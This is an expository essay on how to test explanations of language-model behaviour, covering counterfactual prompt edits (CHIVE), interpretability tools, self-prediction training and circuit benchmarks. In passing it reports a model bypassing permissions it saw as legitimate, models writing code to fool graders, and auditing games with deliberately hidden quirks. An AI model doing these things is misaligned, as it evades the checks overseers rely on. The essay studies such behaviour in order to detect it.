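Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied the idea to the explanations that language models give for their own answers. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The reader's expectation is right if the model does say so, even though penguins can't fly. The researchers had language models write related questions for each explanation, kept those to which the explanation implied an answer, and calculated

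$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x' \in C}\mathbf{1}\big[h(x') = o(x')\big]$$

where $C$ is the set of questions kept, $h(x')$ is the answer the reader expects and $o(x')$ is the answer the model gives.

In one case, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork, but then said pork belly was not hard to find there. On yes-or-no questions, the average precision for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was about 80%. Precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanations, so training models to give explanations people like may not make those explanations more predictive.

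The 80% has no comparison group. The models answered 75.9% of the original questions correctly, so if the related questions were about as hard, someone who knew the right answers and ignored the explanations would have predicted the models' answers nearly as well. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) notes that Chen and colleagues tested only predictions made with explanations, and adds a comparison by having people and language models predict both before and after seeing an explanation.

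### A machine for finding causes

In August 2026, Adam Karvonen and three colleagues published *Would this change your answer?*, a much larger test on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one example, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain an animation script containing a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min". With the values 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers, for instance as 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, it made the mistake in 1 of 30.

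Other edits narrowed down the cause. With the names "upper" and "lower", Gemma was wrong about 57% of the time, and with "multiplier" and "offset" about 10%. Removing the rest of the script made little difference, which counts against the idea that the surrounding code was confusing the model. Adding a comment that explained what the parameters actually do reduced the error rate only from 87% to 73%. The resulting explanation is that names suggesting a range mislead the model. It describes how the prompt affects the model's answers, but not the computation inside the network.

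A system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) carried out this investigation automatically. It has four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model under study answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. **Screen.** Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. **Investigate.** An AI agent tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each.
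4. **Verify.** A separate judge, also a language model, scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

Karvonen and colleagues expected many of the written explanations to be partly wrong, so they used only the measured results as the answer key. They turned the edits into claims of the form "this edit will change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". A claim counted as true if the rate moved by at least 50 points and false if it moved by at most 15, and they discarded the claims in between. The false claims aren't easy to spot, because each describes an edit the agent considered worth trying.

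### Tools that read activations gave no advantage

The researchers then asked whether interpretability tools help anyone judge these claims. The predictor was a language model that read the original conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also consult one of three tools up to five times:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
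- A natural-language autoencoder turns an activation into a written description.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the features that are active, each with a short label.

The table covers 1,294 claims about Gemma. It shows the chance that the predictor gave a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
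|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two tools made Gemini's score much worse. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B, both with and without written reasoning. Karvonen and colleagues varied how many times Opus could consult a tool and how much it could read each time, but the score never rose by more than 0.004. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the instructions and settings for each tool, and repeated the test without filtering out vague or unreliable claims, but neither change made the tools useful.

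The tools did change the predictor's answers. When Opus used the natural-language autoencoder, its accuracy on true claims fell from 73% to 63%, while its accuracy on false claims rose from 74% to 81%. Mostly, the descriptions made Opus more likely to predict that edits wouldn't matter.

In an earlier run, for instance, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch, but the user hadn't named a channel. Gemma filled in "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of a different tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. After reading them, the predictor lowered its probability that changing the default would affect the behaviour from 56% to 32%, but changing it eliminated the behaviour.

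The descriptions usually covered both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. Of 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's output stated the causal link for three (0.6%). The researchers didn't check other tools for this. Vaguer hints were common, but added almost nothing to what the predictor could learn from the conversation. As with probes, finding information in the activations didn't show how the network used it.

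The result is strong evidence about these three tools on this task, but much weaker evidence about explanations that researchers have tested by editing activations. Karvonen and colleagues let the predictor read activations but not edit them or the prompt, because with edits it could run the experiment, or something close to it, instead of predicting the outcome. They suggest that finding causes may require access to the weights or to circuits, or that the activations contain the information and better tools could extract it. A test of explanations built from edits could show the predictor the results of some edits and ask it to predict the results of others.

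### Why the same tools do well in auditing games

The researchers chose these tools because the tools had helped in auditing games. In these games, one team usually trains a model to have a hidden quirk, such as a secret word it must not reveal, and an auditor tries to discover the quirk. A tool counts as helpful if auditors who have it do better than auditors who don't.

A planted quirk tends to leave something in the activations that the conversation doesn't explain. With the secret-word model, one successful strategy is to look for concepts that are active when the model begins its reply but appear nowhere in the conversation. In the CHIVE cases, the cause is usually visible, like the name "max", and the difficulty is telling which of many visible things matters. Success in an auditing game therefore shows that a tool can reveal something hidden, but gives little reason to expect that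 it can identify causes. Karvonen and colleagues add that results in these games can depend heavily on how the quirk was trained into the model.

Perhaps the tools are better at suggesting explanations than at choosing between them. To test this, the researchers used four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had led people to a cause. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired English translations of prompts with replies in the original language. Two Claude models, both trained before those cases were published, read a description of each behaviour and listed possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among a model's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. This suggests that models can often guess such causes from a description of the behaviour, but there were only four cases, and people who already knew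 the causes wrote the descriptions.

### What this means for system cards

Anthropic uses tools like these in its system cards, the reports that AI companies publish about a new model's abilities and safety. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Karvonen and colleagues quote a claim from a recent card that a model saw its bypassing of permissions "as a legitimate strategy". This claim about the model's belief is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have bypassed the permissions had it thought this illegitimate, which is a prediction about what would happen if the belief were edited. They conclude that causal claims based on these tools' outputs are only "suggestive evidence" until someone tests them by intervening.

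This seems right, and it is somewhat more credible because the team includes Anthropic researchers. The team also points out that most case studies in system cards don't report what a reader could have concluded from the conversation alone, so nobody can tell how much the tool added.

The result may not extend to the behaviours that system cards discuss, such as writing code to fool a grader. Most of the behaviours in the test were simpler, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a short story, and a model may represent the more complicated kind more clearly. A tool that detects concealment could also be useful as a warning, even if it can't show that the concealment caused anything. Still, failure on simple cases that anyone can check gives little reason to expect success on complicated cases that nobody can check.

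### Training models to predict themselves

Researchers can train a model to predict its own behaviour instead of explaining the model to an outside observer. In much of this work, they add a cue to the prompt, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and check whether the model detects that the cue changed its answer.

Good results with planted cues may not carry over to other edits. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded models for written reasoning that let a second model predict their answers to changed prompts. The second model's score rose by 35 points with planted cues but by 2 points with more general changes, such as asking about the least of something instead of the most.

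These figures come from different measures. For the general changes, Hase and Potts used accuracy, but for the cues they used

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}}$$

where recall is the share of influenced answers that the second model identifies and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly leaves alone. The training cues changed one model's answers to a set of exam questions 35% of the time. Someone who always predicted "no influence" would be 65% accurate there but have a G-mean of zero, so the two measures can rise by very different amounts. For the general changes, Hase and Potts also deliberately chose questions on which the two models disagreed about the answer, which made prediction harder.

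The improvement can still be narrow. Training raised the G-mean from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. Hase and Potts also saw no transfer between planted cues and general changes.

Karvonen and colleagues used the CHIVE claims as training data instead. They showed a model one of its own conversations, asked whether a certain edit would change its behaviour, and trained it to answer yes or no correctly. They trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B this way, on roughly 40,000 claims each.

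Both models improved on claims from new investigations, including ones based on a different source of conversations. They also improved on planted cues, which the training hadn't targeted. Before training, the smaller model answered "yes" almost every time when asked whether removing the user's stated opinion would change its verdict on a moral dilemma. Afterwards, it answered "yes" in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. The larger model still missed most of the cases where the opinion had mattered, because it rarely answered "yes", but its probabilities separated the two kinds of case better than before training.

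This is broader generalization than Hase and Potts found. But on new investigations, the trained models only matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had no special training and read the same conversations.

### Predicting without explaining

A model that predicts its own behaviour might have privileged access, meaning information about its internal state that outsiders lack, or it might just have learned which kinds of edit tend to matter. To distinguish these possibilities, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about themselves and on the same number of claims about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as the other predicted its own, despite having no access to the other's activations.

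*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports evidence for privileged access. The paper trains Qwen3.6-27B, partly with edits generated by CHIVE's method, to act as an "observer" that answers questions about the model's own behaviour. It then tests how well the observer detects problems such as flattery, lying and cheating on coding tasks. The observer scored 0.907 on the scale used in the table above, while two larger models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647.

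Access to the model's internals may not fully explain the large gap. A different outside model, with no training on this data, scored 0.828 by reading the conversations. The two trained outside models scored much lower, so they may have been poor at the task. The test's questions were also mostly about what the model had already done, whereas CHIVE's are about what an edit would change.

Even real privileged access wouldn't be an explanation. An exact copy of a network perfectly predicts the result of every edit, because one can edit the copy and run it, but nobody would call the copy an explanation. A trained predictor may be enough for a pragmatist who only wants forecasts, at least for cases like those it was trained on. But the predictor doesn't show what to expect in a new kind of case, or why.

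Karvonen and colleagues directly observed the gap between predicting and explaining when they trained other versions of the two models to write out the causes of their behaviour. The smaller model's explanations cited the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where it had affected the verdict and 82% of the cases where it hadn't, so they gave almost no information about whether the opinion mattered. Yet the version trained to answer yes or no could distinguish these cases. The larger model's explanations did better, citing the opinion in 61% of the cases where it mattered and 31% where it didn't.

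When other models used the written explanations to judge CHIVE claims, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues contrast this with a study by Harry Mayne and colleagues, also from 2026, which found that models' explanations helped to predict their behaviour. Mayne and colleagues studied decisions based on tables of data, where there are presumably fewer possible causes to confuse.

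Written reasoning can mislead in the same way. When Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 answers, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. When the show was moved from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 answers.

Measuring how much an explanation improves someone's predictions is therefore a better test than measuring how well a model predicts its own behaviour. But if the edits only change prompts, even a perfect score can't show which algorithm the network runs, as the toy networks P and Q showed.

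The same is true of Gemma's mistake. The names "max" and "min" might make the model misread the function. Or it might work out the function correctly but then summarise it with the usual description of functions with those parameters. The investigation found that Gemma's step-by-step working was correct and only its summary was wrong, which gives some support to the second account. But both accounts predict that renaming the parameters will help. An edit inside the network could distinguish the two accounts by stopping the names from directly influencing the summary, while preserving their effect on how the model reads the code. The mistake should persist if the first account is right and disappear if the second is.

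## How to design an edit that separates rival explanations

Gemma's mistake about the random-number function can serve as an example. A fair test of whether the names "max" and "min" make the model misread the code or only distort its summary could go like this:

1. Write down the rivals. A third possibility here is that the names do both.
2. Find an edit on which the rivals disagree. While the model writes its summary, the researcher replaces the activations it reads at the parameter names with those from a run where the names are "a" and "b". The model's reading of the rest of the code stays as it was. If the names also appear in the model's written working, the edit has to cover them there too.
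3. Choose a measure that shows the disagreement. The share of answers that give the wrong range will do. Whether the wording changes won't, because almost any edit could change that.
4. Write down the predictions. If Gemma misreads the code, the edited model should still be wrong in about 26 of 30 answers, as it was with the original names. If only the summary goes wrong, the number should fall to about 1, as it did with "a" and "b". A number in between would suggest both.
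5. Make control edits. The same replacement at the parameter names of an unrelated function should leave the mistake in place. If the main edit involves training, the controls need just as much.
6. Repeat the analysis on an untrained network if it involves searching for a location or training a map, because such searches can succeed even with random weights.
7. Measure side effects. If the edited model can no longer summarise any function, the mistake may disappear for that reason alone.

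### Measures that hide a disagreement

Scoring only the label hid the difference between the two stories about network Q. Ignoring the direction of an effect can hide a difference too. *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation* (2026) scores a circuit by

$$\frac{|T_{\text{circuit}} - T_{\text{corrupt}}|}{|T_{\text{full}} - T_{\text{corrupt}}|}$$

where $T_{\text{full}}$ is the model's response to the normal input, $T_{\text{corrupt}}$ its response to a corrupted one, and $T_{\text{circuit}}$ its response when only the circuit's connections process the normal input. If the normal input raises the response from 0 to 10, a circuit that pushes it to 10 and a circuit that pushes it to −10 both score 1. The formula ignores direction on purpose, to capture a circuit's total influence. But it couldn't separate two explanations that disagree about whether a circuit promotes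 an answer or suppresses it.

The type of ablation also matters. According to *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, a LessWrong post, replacing activations with their averages can give very different results from replacing them with values from another input, and often neither is clearly correct. A commenter replied that a clear enough question determines the right ablation. For example, someone who wants to know how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch should set everything else to zero. The commenter seems right, which is another reason to write down the rival explanations before choosing the edit.

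An edit should also remove exactly what the explanation treats as unnecessary. Suppose a circuit includes a component but only two of its ten outgoing connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that most studies would keep all ten when testing this circuit. The component can then affect the output through connections that the explanation leaves out, so the circuit may seem more accurate than it is.

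*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports several measures separately because they don't always agree. A circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour well but be of little use in an application. Researchers could pick the most favourable measure afterwards, unless they name the main one in their written prediction.

Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* shows the benefit of committing in advance. The experiment compared ways of grouping small pieces of a network's weights into mechanisms. Before running it, Mayner chose a primary method, which measured similarity by how the pieces affect the output, and predicted that it would recover the known mechanisms best. A measure that groups pieces that matter at the same time did better. Without the written prediction, someone would have been free to present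 that measure as the one expected to do best. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, also limits this freedom by fixing the inputs that supply replacement activations and keeping a test set private.

### How much a successful edit is worth

Suppose a researcher claims that one attention head controls truthfulness, and an optimised edit at that head makes the model truthful. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the same kind of edit works at other heads. In Wang and Veitch's experiment, it worked at 5 of 24 random heads, so an edit at a head with no special role succeeds about 21% of the time.

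The calculation needs two more numbers, and both are assumptions. One is a 0.9 chance that the edit would succeed if the behaviour really were localized at the chosen head. The other is prior odds of 1 to 20 that it is. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{localized})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{not localized})} = \frac{0.9}{5/24} \approx 4.3, \qquad \frac{1}{20} \times 4.3 \approx 0.22, \qquad \frac{0.22}{1 + 0.22} \approx 18\%$$

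The edit's success raises the probability that the behaviour is localized there from about 5% to 18%, so the behaviour is still probably not localized there. The table shows how this probability depends on the control edits. Only the 21% figure comes from an experiment.

| Random heads where the edit works | Likelihood ratio | Probability after a success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 82% |
| 21% | 4.3 | 18% |
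| 50% | 1.8 | 8% |
| 90% | 1 | 5% |

In the last row, the edit works as often at random heads as it would at the right head, so its success is no evidence that the edited head is the right one.

Weak control edits make the evidence look too strong. Wang and Veitch's usual edit often had no noticeable effect at random heads, so someone who compared an optimised edit at the chosen head with the usual edit at random heads might think their result belonged in the first row when it belonged in the second.

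The 21% is also a rough estimate, because it comes from only 24 heads. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 40%, which puts the likelihood ratio between 2 and 10. And the calculation assumes that the researcher tried only one head. If each random head has a 5 in 24 chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten works is $1 - (19/24)^{10} \approx 0.90$. Someone who tries ten heads and reports only a success has therefore provided almost no evidence.

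A control edit of the same size isn't always enough to separate rival explanations. *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation* compares each circuit with random sets of connections of the same size. But an algorithm had already ranked the circuit's connections as the most influential, so the circuit would probably outperform the random sets even if the researchers were wrong about what it does. Hase and colleagues suggest more demanding comparisons. They point out that a successful edit at a suggested location doesn't show that editing there is necessary or the best option, or that edits work better where the evidence for localization is stronger.

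### Two circuits that behave alike

"Which Circuit is it?", a series of LessWrong posts from 2026, tries to separate rival explanations of a tiny network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of two neurons each. The second post, *How far can observation take us*, goes through every subcircuit, meaning every choice of which neurons and connections to keep. Several give the right answer for all four inputs. The researchers number each subcircuit by the neurons it keeps, and concentrate on #34 and #44.

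The first tests changed only the inputs, not anything inside the network, and did not separate subcircuits #34 and #44. Adding noise to the inputs made every subcircuit disagree with the full network some of the time, but didn't clearly favour #34 or #44. On the input (0, 0), #44's raw output seemed to follow the full network's more closely, while #34's yes-or-no answers agreed with the full network's more often overall. Unfamiliar inputs, such as (0, 10) in place of (0, 1), didn't settle the question either.

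The researchers had trained this network on noisy inputs. When they trained another without noise, the subcircuits differed more, but their ranking depended on the test. Subcircuit #44 performed better than #47 on noisy inputs and worse on unfamiliar ones. Some subcircuits performed better than the full network on noisy inputs.

Next, they edited individual neurons. If a neuron belonged to the subcircuit, they set it to the same value in the subcircuit and in the full network, and checked whether the two outputs changed alike. If a neuron was outside the subcircuit, they edited it in the full network only. The output should then stay the same, because that neuron is irrelevant according to the explanation.

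| Edited neuron | Value within its normal range | Value far outside its normal range |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the subcircuit | #34 predicts the full network slightly better than #44 | Most subcircuits pass |
| Outside the subcircuit | Both pass | Both fail |

Only one of the four kinds of edit favoured #34. Extreme values inside the subcircuit didn't distinguish the two candidates, probably because the network uses tanh, which levels off at 1 and −1. When the inputs to the neurons are large enough, different subcircuits therefore give the same result. Normal values outside the subcircuit had little effect on the output, so they didn't distinguish the two either.

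Every candidate subcircuit failed when the researchers set neurons outside it to extreme values. They correctly conclude that a circuit isn't fully isolated from the rest of the network, but almost any explanation would fail this test. Suppose an excluded neuron connects to a neuron in the next layer with a weight of 0.01. At its normal maximum of 1, it adds only 0.01 to that neuron's input, but at 500 it adds 5. The failure shows that the excluded neurons are connected to the output, but it doesn't show that they matter on ordinary inputs.

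In the fourth post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, the researchers swap activations between a clean run and a corrupted one. They treat the whole subcircuit as one block and the rest of the network as another, and give each subcircuit four scores:

- **Sufficiency:** whether putting the subcircuit's clean activations into the corrupted run restores the clean output.
- **Necessity:** whether putting its corrupted activations into the clean run destroys the clean output.
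- **Completeness:** whether the clean output stays absent when the rest of the network gets clean activations in the corrupted run.
- **Independence:** whether the clean output survives when the rest of the network gets corrupted activations in the clean run.

Several subcircuits scored perfectly on sufficiency and necessity, but #34 alone scored highest on completeness and independence. So only the swaps that changed what each explanation leaves out separated the candidates.

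These scores presumably differ because each swap fixes only the activations it replaces, and later parts of the network recompute. Repairing a subcircuit in a corrupted network can therefore give a different result from corrupting the rest of a clean network, even though both seem to produce a clean subcircuit in a corrupted network.

The number 34 also covers only which neurons to keep. Several versions with different connections had identical scores, so the swaps could not determine which connections belong in the explanation. The post proposes studying the weights next. One way would be to delete a connection that one version includes and another omits, then check whether the full network's raw output changes.

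Nobody can check whether #34 is the right answer. The researchers know the network computes XOR because they trained it to, but they didn't choose how it would do so.

### When the predicted effect doesn't appear

A failed edit counts against an explanation only if the edit would probably have worked had the explanation been right. In the truthfulness example, a failure at the chosen head has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.79, or about 0.13, which is fairly strong evidence against that head. This assumes that the method succeeds at the right head 90% of the time. If it succeeds only 30% of the time, the ratio is 0.7/0.79, or about 0.89, and the failure is very weak evidence because, as Duhem's argument implies, the editing method may be at fault.

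Wang and Veitch's work includes an example of a result limited by the editing method. In the earlier study that they repeated, applying the usual edit to all 1,024 heads made the model no more truthful than applying it to the 16 selected ones. When Wang and Veitch optimised an edit that could use every head, it worked far better, so the earlier result didn't show that the other heads had nothing to add.

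An edit can also fail because the network has a backup for the edited component. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that tests that change a possible cause and look for a different outcome don't properly capture cases where several causes are each sufficient. If removing component A leaves the answer unchanged, a researcher can test whether component B is a backup for A by removing both components and then restoring only A.

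| How the network produces the answer | Remove A only | Remove both, then restore A |
|---|---|---|
| A or B is enough | Answer survives | Answer returns |
| It needs both A and B | Answer disappears | Answer stays absent |
| Only B matters | Answer survives | Answer stays absent |

The two edits together separate all three explanations, though neither does so alone. They work only if the researcher has thought of B and the tool removes and restores components properly. To check the tool, researchers need a positive control, a case where they already know that the edit should work.

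### Networks with a known mechanism

Circuits found by hand are imperfect positive controls. For the sentence about Mary and John, Bayat Makou and colleagues report that different combinations of search method and measure find different, incomplete sets of the attention heads in the accepted circuit. The search methods may be at fault, but the accepted circuit could also be wrong.

Tracr, a tool from 2023, avoids this doubt by compiling a short program into a transformer's weights. The resulting networks are unrealistic, however, because most of their weights and activations are zero. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 more realistic transformers to follow known circuits, nearly all taken from Tracr programs. During training, they swapped activations both in the original circuit and in the matching parts of the new network, and penalised the network when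 the outputs differed. They also swapped activations in parts of the network that should be idle, and penalised any change in the output. Without this second penalty, a network could answer perfectly and match the circuit on every swap while still doing some of the work in those parts.

Gupta and colleagues used 16 of these networks to compare five methods of finding circuits. One of the best was ACDC, which edits the network to test which connections matter. An earlier comparison had found it about as good as subnetwork probing, which learns which parts to keep. On the networks with known circuits, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004). A randomly chosen ACDC score would beat a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time.

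But the weaker methods may have failed because of the test networks. Some of these methods rely on gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each number inside a network would affect the output. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until every swap succeeded. A method that fails on such small gradients might work in an ordinary model. So they seem to go too far when they suggest that a method that can't find accurate circuits in their test networks won't give faithful results in the most advanced language models.

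The known answer may also depend on the type of edit. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with their averages, only the parts in the built-in circuit affected the output. When they set activations to zero, parts outside the circuit did too. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers already consider zero ablation unreliable.

Circuits that were deliberately built into a model can also test the criteria researchers use to judge a circuit. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues turned such criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits from earlier research. The built-in circuits met the criteria, while those discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees. Because the built-in circuits passed, the weaker results for the discovered circuits are less likely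 to be due to faulty tests.

*MIB*, a more recent benchmark, includes one network with a built-in circuit. On this network, a method's score is the chance that it ranks a connection from the circuit above one from outside it. The best method scored 0.81 and a random ranking scored 0.44. The best method therefore ranked the wrong connection higher about one time in five. Because these scores come from only one network, they don't show which method is best in general.

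The other part of *MIB* tests methods for finding where ordinary language models represent particular variables, such as the carried 1 in addition. Gemma-2's results for the carried 1 were no better than chance. Nobody built that variable into Gemma-2, so the methods may have missed it or the model may add numbers in some other way.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition based on *MIB*, describes notable gains over the early scores in finding circuits, partly from combining several methods, and significant gains in finding variables, partly from non-linear maps. The gains in finding variables need to be compared with results from an untrained network before they count as progress, because a flexible map can perform the algorithm itself even when the network doesn't.

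*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) reports that its method almost completely recovers known subnetworks built into a series of toy models. But the paper introduces both the method and the toy models, so an independent benchmark would be a harder test.

A researcher planning an edit can replace the assumed 0.9 with a measurement from these networks. If the edit works at the built-in location in 12 of 20 networks, the estimate becomes 0.6. With the same random heads as before, the likelihood ratio for a success falls from 4.3 to 2.9. The estimate may still be too high for a large language model, because each *InterpBench* network is tiny and has only one task, so the edit has no other computations to disturb.
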